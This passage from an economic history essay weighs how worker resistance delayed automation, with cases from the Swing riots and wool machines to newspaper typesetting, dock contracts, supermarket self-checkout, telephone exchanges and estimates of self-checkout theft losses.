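This comparison could understate the effect of machines on riots, because farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, or overstate it, because some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as what economists call an instrument, meaning something that affects riots only through its effect on the number of machines. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and English farmers found it harder to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines,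 but they did not differ noticeably from others in poor relief, population density or unrest before 1830.

The calculation then takes three steps:

1. A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a similar parish with none.
2. It also had 0.218 fewer riots.
3. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each recorded machine caused 0.218 ÷ 0.034 = 6.4 riots.

Allowing for regional differences, the estimate is 6.6. Both figures are more than 16 times as large as the simple comparison gives, probably in large part because newspaper advertisements missed many machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked a threshing machine, only 36, or 11%, had advertised one. If the advertisements recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, then 6.4 riots per recorded machine is only about 0.7 per actual machine, which is still a large effect but a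 more believable one.

Labourers who could find other work had less reason to riot. In the half of parishes nearer a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because they could not apply the soil test to the smaller groups of parishes.

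Whether riots delayed machines is a separate question from how machines affected riots. Caprettini and Voth wrote in the abstract of their 2017 discussion paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, that in the areas affected by the riots "technology adoption and patenting rates slowed down for decades thereafter." The abstract gave no figure for the slowdown. They kept the sentence when they revised the paper in October 2019, but it does not appear in the abstract of their draft dated 9 December 2019 or of the published article. The published article's main text counts machines only up to 1830 and riots only up to 1832, and it has no estimate of a later slowdown.

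Caprettini and Voth published their finding that machines caused riots but left out their finding that riots delayed machines. They do not explain the omission in the article, and it does not prove that the result was wrong. Journals often ask for shorter papers, and this one appeared in a journal of short articles. But the published study is not evidence that the Swing riots held back technology. Even the original comparison would have needed careful interpretation, because the riot areas started with more machines. Later adoption could have slowed there because the farmers who wanted a machine already had one.

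The remaining evidence for a delay is older and less precise. Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Mokyr gives no figures and calls the machines "steam threshers", although horses or water drove most of them.

A delay is plausible because many farmers had little to lose by giving up the machines. They paid local taxes to support unemployed labourers, so a farmer who saved money on threshing might pay some of it back in poor relief. The radical journalist William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, wrote after the riots that threshing machines were "by no means a profitable concern", as Griffin reports in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. Farmers' barns and haystacks were also easy to burn. Some Norfolk magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, but in December 1830 Lord Melbourne,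 the Home Secretary, told magistrates to protect the machines like any other property. The labourers still had some influence over the people who made decisions in their own parishes, even though the national government was against them.

### Wool in the West of England and Yorkshire

*Before the Luddites* (Randall, 1991) compares the wool trade in the West of England, mainly Gloucestershire, Wiltshire and Somerset, with that in the West Riding of Yorkshire. Both regions had access to the same machines and were under the same Parliament. Resistance to several machines lasted longer in the West of England, partly because the two regions organised their work differently.

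The clearest example is the scribbling engine, which combed out fleece before spinning. In Yorkshire, small clothiers employed journeymen who did several jobs in the workshop besides scribbling, so a journeyman whose master bought an engine could do something else. Some opposition arose in the mid-1780s but soon faded. In the West of England, wealthy clothiers directly employed specialist scribblers, who could lose their whole livelihood to an engine. When Joseph Phelps tried to introduce one at Bradford-on-Avon in 1791, he met fierce opposition, and so did manufacturers elsewhere in Wiltshire and Somerset.

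Protests in Somerset may have delayed the spinning jenny, which let one person spin several threads at once, by about ten years. According to Griffin, protests there in 1776 and 1781 prevented widespread use until the late 1780s. Counting from the first protest may overstate the delay, since Somerset's clothiers would not all have bought jennies in 1776 even if nobody had objected. In Lancashire, crowds attacked the first jennies in 1768 and 1769, but the cotton trade was growing fast enough to absorb the displaced workers, and opposition to these small machines soon ended.

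In 1802, the Wiltshire shearmen went on strike and set fires to resist finishing machines, and even farm workers refused to help put the fires out. Some employers raised wages for a time, and many shut down their machines. Griffin estimates that all but the most determined firms went without the machines for several years. The Trowbridge petition suggests a longer delay, but only in that town.

So the West did mechanise later in these branches. But Yorkshire workers did not welcome every machine either. The county's croppers had also kept finishing machines scarce, and by the figures given earlier it had only five gig mills in 1806. Like workers in the West, Yorkshire workers resisted where a machine threatened a specialised and well-organised trade, but their region had fewer such trades.

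Mokyr writes that where resistance was well organised, as in the West, the industry "lost out and declined", and cites Randall in support. Ten years without jennies cannot have helped the West, but the timing makes it hard to blame machine-breaking for most of the decline. By a common estimate, Yorkshire's share of English woollen output rose from about a fifth in 1700 to about three-fifths in 1800, and much of this shift came before the first jenny riot in Somerset. Yorkshire made cheaper cloth for growing markets, while the West specialised in fine broadcloth that was going out of fashion.

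### Newspaper printers

Newspaper compositors, who set type, are the best example of workers who could easily stop production. Until the 1960s most worked at a Linotype, a machine with a keyboard that cast each line of text in hot metal. The operator retyped what a journalist had written and decided where each line should end.

Computers took over this work in stages. At first a typist punched the text onto paper tape, a computer worked out the line breaks and hyphens, and the tape drove the casting machine. Then phototypesetters replaced the metal by printing columns of text on photographic paper. Finally, journalists typed their articles straight into the computer. Nobody had to retype them, so little of the compositor's job was left.

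A strike hurts a newspaper more than it hurts most businesses. A coal company can build up stocks before a strike and sell them during it, but a newspaper can't print the news in advance or sell it late. It loses the advertising money for good, and some readers may not come back, while it still has to pay rent, interest and much of its payroll. A few hundred compositors could do this much damage to a paper that employed thousands because they set all the type and their union controlled who could do the work.

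This closely resembles the coalition Parente and Prescott describe, including its inefficiency. American contracts often required newspapers to have their own compositors reset certain advertisements that had arrived ready to print. The compositors then melted down the new type without using it.

#### New York

In December 1962, at the height of the Christmas advertising season, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union struck four New York papers. The owners of five others closed them too, so that no paper could profit from another's strike. The stoppage lasted 114 days. The local's president, Bertram Powers, wanted higher pay, a shorter week and limits on typesetting from punched tape. He won part of each demand.

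The *New York Times* estimated afterwards that the papers had lost more than $100 million in revenue, or nearly $900,000 a day. Their net loss was smaller because they saved on wages and paper. More than 19,000 employees lost $50 million in pay and benefits, and most of them were not compositors. The union paid its members strike benefits, so the compositors bore only a modest share of the cost of their strike.

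They could not avoid longer-term harm. By 1967, four of the city's seven big dailies had disappeared. Television and the move to the suburbs were also taking readers and advertisers away, but more than three months without revenue must have weakened papers that were already in trouble.

In July 1974 the union agreed to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* automate typesetting, under a contract that ran until 1984 and guaranteed about 1,800 compositors jobs for life. By then a strike was a weaker threat, because managers and office staff could operate the new equipment. The *Times* produced its last hot-metal edition in July 1978.

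The length of the delay depends on which machine is counted. By 1963 the *Los Angeles Times*, which had no typographical union, was using a computer to prepare tape. The New York papers were 11 years behind that date. But that system still needed typists, casting machines and people to assemble the metal. Equipment that could replace Linotypes altogether became practical for a large daily only in the early 1970s. If the New York papers would otherwise have started to install it between 1970 and 1972, the union delayed them by two to four years.

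#### London

The London compositors held out longer. In 1978 the Thomson Organisation, which owned *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*, demanded new agreements on staffing, unofficial strikes and computer typesetting. Thomson wanted journalists and advertising staff to type directly into the system, but the compositors' union, the National Graphical Association, insisted that its members do all the typing. On 1 December Thomson stopped publishing both papers to pressure the unions into agreeing.

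They stayed shut for almost a year, which cost Thomson about £40 million. Rival papers printed extra copies to attract the missing readers and hired some of the idle printers. London's owners were competing with one another, whereas the New York owners had closed together. When *The Times* reappeared in November 1979, the compositors still had their exclusive right to the keyboards. Thomson sold the papers to Rupert Murdoch in 1981. *The Times* began using computer typesetting in 1982, but compositors still retyped what the journalists wrote.

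Murdoch ended this in January 1986. His company, News International, had secretly equipped a plant at Wapping in east London and recruited staff with the help of the electricians' union. When about 5,500 printers and other workers went on strike, the company dismissed them and moved all four of its national papers to Wapping, where journalists typed their own articles into the computer. The strikers picketed for just over a year and lost.

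This delay is easier to estimate, because Thomson's 1978 plan shows what the owner would have done if the union had agreed. Direct typing arrived a little over seven years after Thomson tried to impose it. Measured from 1976, when the *Nottingham Evening Post* introduced it, the delay would be about ten years, but a provincial evening paper was a simpler business than *The Times*.

| | When it could have come | When it came | Estimated delay |
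|---|---|---|---|
| New York: computer-prepared tape | 1963 | 1974 | up to 11 years |
| New York: full replacement of Linotypes | 1970 to 1972 | from 1974 | 2 to 4 years |
| London: computer typesetting by compositors | 1978 | 1982 | about 4 years |
| London: direct typing by journalists | 1976 to 1978 | 1986 | 7 to 10 years |

These estimates rest on the assumption that the owners would have adopted the equipment quickly without the unions. It was expensive and unreliable at first, and some owners might have waited a few years anyway, so the delay the unions caused could be shorter than estimated.

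The state also mattered in London. Laws passed between 1980 and 1984 restricted sympathy strikes and picketing away from a striker's own workplace. When the main union of print and distribution workers told its members not to handle Murdoch's papers, a court seized its funds. Police kept the road into the plant open, and lorries carried the papers that had previously gone by rail, where union members might have refused to load them. In 1986 the printers were no less determined than in 1978, and far more of them were on strike, but Murdoch could now publish *The Times* without them.

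## The view that resistance changes the terms, not the outcome

The third view is that resistance can usually achieve, at most, a bargain like the one the New York printers made in 1974, when they agreed to automation in return for jobs for life. The London printers held out and lost their jobs in 1986. Unions seldom stop automation, but they can influence who bears the losses through job guarantees, advance notice, payments to workers who leave, and attrition, which means cutting staff by not replacing those who go.

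Such bargains are possible because an employer can share a machine's savings with the workers. Suppose the cashiers in the supermarket example could keep the six self-checkout stations out for a year. The delay would cost the shop $146,000, so it would be better off paying the cashiers $100,000 for their consent. The cashiers would be better off accepting if they expected to lose in the end. If they could hold out for only a month, they would have about $12,000 to bargain over. Workers who cannot delay a machine at all therefore have little to bargain with.

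### The West Coast docks

Longshoremen, or dockers, on the American West Coast made the best-known bargain of this kind. In the 1950s they still moved most cargo by hand, and their union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, had won rules that kept the number of men high. Its president, Harry Bridges, thought the union would eventually lose a fight over these rules and should sell them instead. Employers put $1.5 million into a fund as a first instalment, and the two sides signed the full agreement on 18 October 1960.

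The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". The union had limited the weight of a sling load, the bundle a ship's gear lifts at one time. That limit now applied only to loads longshoremen built in the old way, and employers set the size of the rest. Employers also no longer had to pay longshoremen to unpack and restack goods that arrived on pallets.

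The minimum gang for general cargo became eight men, plus a boss in some ports. Employers had to add four men when cargo was loaded by hand but not when machines stowed it, so machinery could cut a loading gang from twelve men to eight. If the two sides could not agree on how many men a new method needed, the employer could use its own figure while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. The union kept the right to object to unsafe work and to a "speed-up", meaning an excessive load on an individual worker.

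In return, employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, for a total of $29 million including the first instalment. That was about $1,900, or $350 a year, for each of the roughly 15,000 fully registered longshoremen and clerks. Part of the money paid for retirement benefits, and a man who retired at 65 after 25 years' service received $7,920. The rest funded a guarantee of weekly pay if the new methods left too little work, but the guarantee did not cover slumps in trade. Employers could withhold up to $13,650, about a day's share of their yearly payment, for each day of a stoppage that the agreement prohibited.

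The guarantee covered all "present" fully registered men, "minus attrition", so the number of protected men would shrink as they retired, died or left, and no new men would be added. The guarantee did not cover the less senior longshoremen known as B-men, or the casual workers below them.

By the usual estimate, output per hour rose by about 40% between 1960 and 1965, so the same work took about 29% fewer hours. Most of the early gain came from dropping the old rules, since containers still carried little of the coast's cargo. But cargo volume grew so quickly that employers never had to pay the wage guarantee, and in 1966 the fully registered men shared out the $13 million set aside for it. The losses came later, as containers took over. The registered workforce fell by more than a third between 1960 and the mid-1980s, largely through retirement.

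Employers seem to have gained more from the agreement than longshoremen did, and many longshoremen thought so too. In 1971 they began their first coastwide strike since 1948, which lasted more than four months. But it is hard to argue that they would have done better by refusing a deal in 1960. The men with the most to lose got an income guarantee and a comfortable retirement. Without a deal, the growth in trade that protected everyone else might have gone to cheaper ports.

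The bargain did not end the dispute over automation. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *ILWU/PMA Pacific Coast Longshore and Clerks' Agreement Memorandum of Understanding* (2008), the union accepted the employers' right to automate terminals. Fortune (2024) reports that California ports then became the first in the country to move containers with driverless vehicles, which eliminated hundreds of jobs. When the union opposed automation at a Los Angeles terminal in 2019, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) wrote to the port that both the 1960 agreement and more recent contracts allowed it.

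In the 2023 contract the union won a set number of mechanics at automated terminals, but S&P Global reports that the union had less success in offsetting its earlier concessions. It has done better outside the contract. The Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that by May 2026 union pressure had slowed automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach "to a snail's pace". People at the two ports told the magazine that a terminal now needed the union's support when it asked the port commission for approval. The union had conceded the right to automate, but it could still delay automation because employers also needed permission from politicians. This is better evidence for the second view than for the third.

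### The East Coast income guarantee

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockers on the East and Gulf Coasts, resisted containers for longer but also ended up bargaining over compensation. In November 1960 a board of arbitrators ordered shipping lines to pay a royalty on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The award, reprinted in the union's current *Master Contract* with the employers' group USMX, set the rate at 35 cents a ton on ordinary ships and $1 on ships with a large share of their space fitted for containers. Either side could ask for a new rate if containers destroyed more or less work than expected.

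Shipping lines still pay the dollar, along with two similar royalties added in 1971 and 1977. Two of the three now supplement wages, and the third pays for health care. The original dollar was never tied to inflation, so it now buys about a tenth of what it did in 1960.

New York's longshoremen won more valuable terms in a contract negotiated in 1964 and 1965. They accepted a reduction in the standard gang from 20 men to 17, and employers guaranteed eligible men pay for 1,600 hours a year whether or not there was work. After another strike in 1968 and 1969, the guarantee rose to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year. Men without work had to report to a hiring centre to collect the guaranteed pay.

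Employers funded the income guarantee through charges on cargo, which made New York more expensive than rival ports. In later decades they also paid men to retire early. The number of longshoremen at the port fell from more than 20,000 in the mid-1960s to fewer than 5,000 at the end of the 1990s. Although the guarantee did not save these jobs, many of the men who lost their work kept their income.

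Air Freight News (2023) argues that West Coast ports gained from accepting machines in 1960, while resistance in the East brought no such benefit. But it attributes the West's growth to a surge in trade with Asia, which would have favoured Pacific ports whatever the unions did. The East Coast did not keep containers out either, since the first American container service began at Newark in 1956.

### The 2024 strike and the new port contract

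The ILA's next large dispute over machines began in June 2024. The union broke off contract talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate system to admit lorries without union labour, which the union called a breach of the existing contract (Steel Market Update, 2024). On 1 October, 45,000 longshoremen went on strike. They went back after three days with a promise to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years. But the truce depended on an agreement about automation by 15 January (Fortune, 2025).

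The main disagreement was over rail-mounted gantry cranes, which straddle stacks of containers in the yard and do much of the stacking automatically. They came into use in Virginia in 2007 and in New York and New Jersey in 2014 (Angell, 2024, *ILA targets rail-mounted gantry cranes amid impasse in port labor talks*). Harold Daggett, president of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), argued that they were 95% automated, with an operator needed only for "the last six feet" as a container came down onto a lorry, according to FreightWaves' *Union, employers resume war of words in East Coast port contract dispute*. Employers replied that they could not grow without new technology. In December President-elect Trump backed the union, which called his support a major boost. Members approved the contract in February 2025 with nearly 99% in favour, and it runs until 30 September 2030.

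The contract bans fully automated terminals and fully automated equipment for handling containers, and defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans ship-to-shore cranes operated remotely. An employer that wants other new technology must not buy it until the two sides have agreed on staffing and protections for workers or have completed this procedure:

1. The employer writes to the union and to a joint technology committee, describing the equipment, its effects and the proposed staffing.
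2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to negotiate. They can try out the equipment for up to about 30 days of this time.
3. If they fail, the joint committee has 30 days to settle what remains.
4. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days.
5. The arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing, and the decision is binding.

If every stage takes its full time, the procedure lasts 210 days plus the hearing. The previous contract barred semi-automated equipment "until both parties agree to workforce protections and staffing levels". Read alone, that clause gave the union a veto. Now an employer can get an answer from an arbitrator in well under a year. The union gave up some of its power to delay semi-automated machines in return for stronger terms on how many people work with them.

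The union won staffing rules for yard cranes. Existing cranes keep their existing staffing. An operator may run a new crane remotely but must control the container's vertical and horizontal movement. There must be at least one operator for each crane whenever a terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time. This staffing ratio removes much of the saving from cranes that could otherwise share an operator. A terminal found in breach by an audit must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for the port's workers, and the union may stop work if the terminal will not admit the breach.

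A dispute in Virginia has already tested these terms. In August 2025 the union sued the Virginia Port Authority, alleging that automated cranes had been installed at a Norfolk terminal without the consultation the contract requires. State agencies in Virginia may not bargain with unions, so a separate operating company employs the workers and is party to the contract. The authority argued that it therefore had no obligation to recognise the contract. As Chirls reports in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*, a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 on mainly technical grounds, and the union can refile it. The project has continued, and in November Progressive Railroading's *Virginia port reaches terminal modernization milestone* reported further progress. Contractual limits on automation protect workers less if the organisation that buys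 the machines is not bound by the contract.

Daggett does not regard the matter as settled either. In November 2025 he called on dockworkers around the world to strike against companies that automate, according to Spencer (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposes the idea. But in August 2026 he told his own members that they must move more containers per hour because "this contract is costing them a ton of money", according to the International Longshoremen's Association's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026). He evidently accepts that higher pay makes machines more attractive to employers.

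### Andrews's supermarket study

Supermarket cashiers have much less power than dockers, because a shop can train a replacement in a day or two. The sociologist Christopher Andrews, in *The End of the (Checkout) Line*, studied what a union could still win for them. He spent six months interviewing fifteen managers at seven stores of a unionised chain in the north-eastern United States, which he calls SuperFood, as well as the president of the union local. He also watched staff and customers in the stores. The chain had about 200 stores and 30,000 employees. The interviews must date from before July 2009, when the federal minimum wage rose above the chain's starting pay of $6.60 an hour.

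The chain's contract required it to give notice of major new technology and, if the union asked, to meet before introducing it. Under a further clause on "electronic checkout systems", the chain had to list everyone regularly assigned to a store on the day such a system came into use, and those employees "shall not be removed from the Employer's payroll" because of the system. The chain could still transfer them or lay them off for other reasons.

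One manager, whom Andrews calls Barry, said that when the machines came in, head office told managers "Don't cut your hours" and had them find the savings through attrition. If a cashier who worked 20 hours a week left, Barry might not hire another. The store lost those 20 hours, but a colleague on 35 hours still had 35, and Barry concluded that "it didn't hurt anybody".

Head office had gone further than the contract required. The clause kept people on the payroll but did not mention their hours, so a part-time cashier cut from 20 hours a week to five would still be on the payroll. A manager said there was no explicit agreement with the union, and explained that the company's founder had disliked strikes because they disrupted customers. If so, the cashiers were protected partly by the possibility that they would strike.

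Andrews thinks the contract was perhaps the main reason self-checkout had not reduced employment at the chain. His interviews do not establish this, because he had no non-union stores to compare and did not publish the stores' staffing records. The managers also gave him other reasons for keeping staff. One said he would hire twenty cashiers the next day if he could find them. Another said the company wanted no more than 17% or 18% of sales to go through self-checkout, so that customers would still deal with people. Such a store has little reason to dismiss anyone, even without the clause. The clause matters more where a store needs fewer cashiers, as Barry's did.

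### What an attrition clause costs and whom it protects

Suppose the supermarket has 40 cashiers who each work 20 hours a week, and the six stations save a net 200 hours a week, or ten of these jobs. The contract forbids dismissals and cuts in hours, so the shop has to wait for ten people to leave. If turnover is 60% a year, 24 cashiers leave each year, or two a month, and the ten jobs are gone in five months.

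During those five months the shop pays for work it no longer needs. It starts with ten surplus cashiers and ends with none, so it has five on average. They cost $2,000 a week in total, or about $43,000 over the five months, which lengthens the payback period from ten months to 13. The table shows the same calculation for lower turnover, assuming that people leave at a steady pace.

| Yearly turnover | Cashiers leaving per year | Time to lose ten jobs | Cost of waiting | Payback |
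|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 5 months | $43,000 | 13 months |
| 30% | 12 | 10 months | $87,000 | 17 months |
| 10% | 4 | 30 months | $260,000 | 31 months |

In every row, all 40 cashiers keep their jobs and hours for as long as they want them, and the shop ends up with 30 cashiers. The clause affects only how quickly the jobs go. The loss falls on the ten people the shop would otherwise have hired, who will probably never know about it.

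The table also suggests why supermarkets and docks made different bargains. Where workers leave quickly, employers may readily agree not to dismiss anyone, because the promise costs them little. Dockers and printers had well-paid jobs and rarely left them. Waiting for them to leave would have taken many years, so employers had reason to offer retirement payments as well.

Cashiers who stay may also be affected, because cutting hours can reduce the money going into their benefit funds. UFCW Local 99, a branch of the American grocery union, tells its members that employers pay into their health and pension funds for every hour worked. Under an arrangement like this, the chain would have stopped contributing for the 20 hours a week that Barry eliminated. Cashiers who left would no longer have needed cover from the health fund, but the pension fund would still have had to pay people who retired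 years ago, with less money coming in.

A clause that keeps a cashier on the payroll does not stop automation from changing the cashier's work. Monash University's *Workers in Transition Automating Retail* (2025), a study of Australian shops, describes employees having to adjust as automated systems rearrange their tasks.

### What grocery unions have won on self-checkout

SuperFood's clause was not unique. Some union contracts effectively prevent grocers from laying people off because of self-checkout, according to Andrews's later book, which the Hartford Business Journal cited in its reporting on a 2019 strike at the New England chain Stop & Shop. Newer agreements have added reviews and promises about hours, but nothing comparable to the dockers' guarantees.

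One example is the Wedge, a co-operative grocer in Minneapolis that was adding self-checkout to its Linden Hills store. The employer agreed in UFCW Local 663's *Letter of Understanding and Agreement* that it did not intend the machines to eliminate checkout jobs or reduce the hours allotted to the checkouts. It also agreed that, if staff asked, it would meet the union after three, six and twelve months and let affected employees attend.

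This letter covers the total hours allotted to the checkouts, which SuperFood's clause left out. The total is for the whole department, so keeping it up would also preserve jobs for people the shop has yet to hire. But the employer says only that it "is not considering" shorter hours for current staff, which is weaker than a promise never to shorten them. The reviews may turn out to be more useful, because they give employees a date on which to show managers that hours have fallen.

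British shop workers have relied more on public argument. Their union, Usdaw, told DW in 2022 that it did not want new technology to cut jobs, and urged shops to invest in staff instead of being "dazzled by new technology". This was an appeal rather than a contract term. In the United States, the UFCW now campaigns for laws on self-checkout as well as bargaining, which suggests it does not expect to get enough through bargaining alone.

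### Non-union rivals and future workers

The president of the SuperFood local gave Andrews the main reason grocery unions cannot ask for more. Walmart, which has no union, was paying about $7 an hour, often without health insurance, and other grocers could not match its prices. He called the result "a race to the bottom". He blamed the chain's shift towards cheap part-time labour on Walmart and the cost of health care, and did not think technology had much to do with it.

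Competition of this kind limits some demands more than others. In the example with 60% turnover, the attrition clause costs the shop a one-time $43,000. A rule requiring a second attendant at the six stations would cost $104,000 every year, or about 2% of sales at those stations, and Walmart would not have to pay it. A unionised grocer can absorb the first cost more easily than the second, which may be why grocery unions have won attrition clauses and dockers have won staffing ratios. The ILA's contract covers container ports from Maine to Texas, so a shipping line cannot easily avoid it by moving to another port on that coast.

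Yet even the dockers have had to make concessions where their employers face competition. Until 2015 most cargo under the ILA contract carried combined charges of $5.10 a ton for royalties and related funds. That year the union and the employers cut the charges to 55 cents a ton on Caribbean cargo at ports from Jacksonville to the western Gulf, because the full rate made it hard for shipping lines that used ILA labour to compete. On a container holding 20 tons, the charge fell from $102 to $11.

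The other objection is that the people who negotiate and vote on these bargains are not the people who lose most from them. In 1960 the West Coast longshoremen sold rules that would have supported jobs for their successors, and shared the money among men who were already fully registered. It is hard to see how they could have done otherwise, since a union answers to its members and nobody can say who would have taken the lost jobs. But a bargain can therefore satisfy everyone who votes on it and still leave a town with fewer jobs for school leavers.

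Newcomers fare better under the current port contract. Dockworkers who start after October 2026 earn $30 an hour, compared with $54 for experienced colleagues, but will reach the top rate after four years of regular work. The rule of one operator per crane also covers future hires, so it preserves jobs for them at least until the contract expires in 2030.

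## The view that theft, faults and customers set the pace

The fourth view is that machines often spread slowly for reasons that have little to do with workers, who then get the credit or the blame for the delay. A supermarket that still runs staffed lanes ten years after it could have replaced them may be keeping a promise to a union. It may also have found that it loses too much stock or annoys too many shoppers with self-checkout, and an outsider cannot easily tell which reason applies.

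A fair test needs a machine that spread slowly although workers did little to stop it. The automatic telephone exchange comes close.

### Telephone exchanges

In a manual telephone exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging a cord into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that let callers connect their own calls. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in June 1978.

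Telephone operators in New England were organised enough to strike over wages in April 1919 and win a pay rise, but operators never ran a sustained national campaign against dial telephones. Some of the loudest objections came from customers. In 1930 the US Senate passed a resolution to remove its dial telephones, complaining that senators now had to do the operator's work.

In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) rule out most of the usual explanations for the delay. AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and was already testing automatic switches in the 1900s. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the change but were too short to account for a delay of so many decades.

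One remaining reason was that AT&T had built its whole business around the operators, including its equipment, prices, billing and customer service. For example, an operator who connected a long-distance call also wrote the billing ticket, so a switch that only connected the lines would have left no record of what to charge. AT&T had to adapt both the switches and the business before they worked well together. When a city changed to dial, the company needed far fewer operators but more engineers, mechanics and managers.

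The other reason was the size of the town. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, and one operator can reach every socket on the board. With 100,000 subscribers there are about 5 billion pairs, and a call may need several operators. Automatic switching was therefore of little use in villages and far more useful in cities, and it reached small places only as they grew and the equipment improved.

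AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so it had much less to fear from competitors than Hobsbawm's mill owners did. Feigenbaum and Gross think regulation, if anything, encouraged AT&T to buy machines, because the company could use the investment to justify higher charges. Even so, a stronger rival might have made AT&T start sooner, since some independent companies were running automatic exchanges in the 1890s.

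Workers who resist a machine that spreads slowly are not necessarily the cause of the delay. If the operators had fought the dial from 1919 onwards, a historian might have wrongly credited them with delaying it by up to 59 years. The threshing machines call for the same caution, because the evidence for a delay is thin. The case is stronger for the London printers, whose employer was ready to introduce computer typesetting when their union refused.

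### What happened to the operators

Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T replaced operators in more than half of its network. Cities changed over in different years, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares young women in cities that had just lost these jobs with those in cities that still had them. Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job than before, because clerical and lower-skilled service work grew, including some new kinds of work.

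The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed individuals from one census to the next, using family trees to help match the records. They found that, a decade after a city changed over, its former operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid occupations or not working at all.

An attrition clause would have shifted the loss to the young women the company no longer hired, who on this evidence could mostly find other work. That is one argument for union bargains that protect current staff at the expense of future staff, at least where other jobs are growing.

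### How much stock self-checkout loses

Retailers' most common complaint about self-checkout is lost stock, which is hard to measure. A shop may count its stock only once a year, and comparing the count with the records shows how much is missing but not which checkout it went through.

Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, used several methods to estimate losses linked to self-checkout in *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018), a study for the industry research group ECR Retail Loss with data from 13 retailers. The simplest was to compare shops with and without the machines. At three grocers, shops with self-checkout lost between 33% and 147% more. The highest figure came from just 32 shops whose machines did not weigh the goods. At the same chain, 740 shops with a weight check lost 52% more than shops without machines. At a non-grocery retailer with at most four closely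 watched machines per shop, shops with self-checkout lost only 8% more. Beck could not check whether the shops were otherwise alike, and busy city-centre shops may have both more machines and more thieves.

In a sample of just over 2,000 shops, Beck also found that losses as a share of sales were 0.21 percentage points higher in shops with 55% to 60% of transactions at self-checkout than in shops where that figure was in the low 30s.

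Beck used video from two retailers, which showed goods passing the scanner without registering. The unscanned goods came to 0.44% of €72 billion in self-checkout sales. Both retailers had turned off their weight checks, which probably raised the figure, but the figure left out people who walked off without paying or rang up items as cheaper ones, such as grapes as carrots.

From all this, Beck judged that a shop loses an extra 0.01% of its total sales for every 1% of sales that go through the machines. That is 1% of the machines' sales, as in the supermarket example. The figure is an experienced researcher's judgement rather than a measurement.

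Hopkins's 2026 study points to a similar range. Losses rose by 22% on average in the first year after a shop introduced self-checkout, according to the University of Leicester, and The Grocer, a British trade magazine, reports that shops with the machines lost 33% more than shops without them. To compare these figures with Beck's, they have to become a share of machine sales:

1. Suppose a grocer lost 0.67% of its sales before, the average Beck used in 2018. A rise of 22% adds 0.15% of total sales.
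2. In shops with self-checkout, 41% of sales go through the machines, according to RetailDetail. The extra loss is therefore 0.15 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.36% of machine sales.
3. If the grocer instead lost 1.5% to begin with, and the increase was 33%, the same calculation gives 1.2%.

### Where the figure of 3.5% to 4% comes from

Knowledge at Wharton gave no source for this much higher estimate, which journalists often repeat. The range probably combines two studies.

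The lower end matches a result from Grabango (2023), a company with an obvious interest in the finding because it sold checkout-free technology as an alternative to self-checkout. It used cameras to compare what shoppers picked up with what they paid for in nearly 5,000 transactions, and reported losses of 3.5% of sales at self-checkout and 0.21% at staffed lanes. The sample was too small for the comparison with cashiers, since only 0.32% of transactions at staffed lanes involved a loss, which would be at most 16 cases even if nearly all the transactions had been at staffed lanes.

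The upper end seems to come from an earlier study by Beck and Hopkins of nearly 12 million shopping trips between December 2013 and February 2015. Security Magazine reported a loss rate of nearly 4% for self-service lanes and smartphone apps together. But ASIS International's *Crime of Opportunity* gives the study's title as *Developments in Retail Mobile Scanning Technologies*, so its main subject was systems that let shoppers scan goods with a phone or handheld device as they walk round the shop.

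Handheld scanning systems lose far more than fixed stations. For Beck's 2018 study, one grocer rechecked every item in nearly 20,000 baskets that shoppers had scanned with them. It found errors in 43% of the baskets and a net loss of 4.68% of sales. The usual practice of quickly checking a few items per basket had found errors in under 3% of trips at other retailers. The 4% figure is therefore believable for handheld scanning, but people have mistakenly applied it to fixed stations. Knowledge at Wharton also confuses the two systems when it lists Wegmans, an American grocer, as having stopped self-checkout in 2022. Wegmans ended a phone-scanning app but kept its fixed stations.

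### The example shop with more theft

The best evidence puts the extra loss at around 1% of machine sales, but some shops will lose much more. If the example supermarket lost 2.5%, that would be $125,000 a year instead of $50,000.

- Yearly gain: $208,000 in labour − $12,000 in maintenance − $125,000 in extra shrink = $71,000
- Payback: $120,000 ÷ $71,000 = 1.69 years, or about 20 months

The table shows the result for the other estimates.

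| Estimate of extra loss | Share of machine sales | Yearly gain | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck's video data, unscanned goods only | 0.44% | $174,000 | 8 months |
| Beck's overall judgement (base example) | 1% | $146,000 | 10 months |
| Upper figure derived from Hopkins | 1.2% | $136,000 | 11 months |
| High-theft shop | 2.5% | $71,000 | 20 months |
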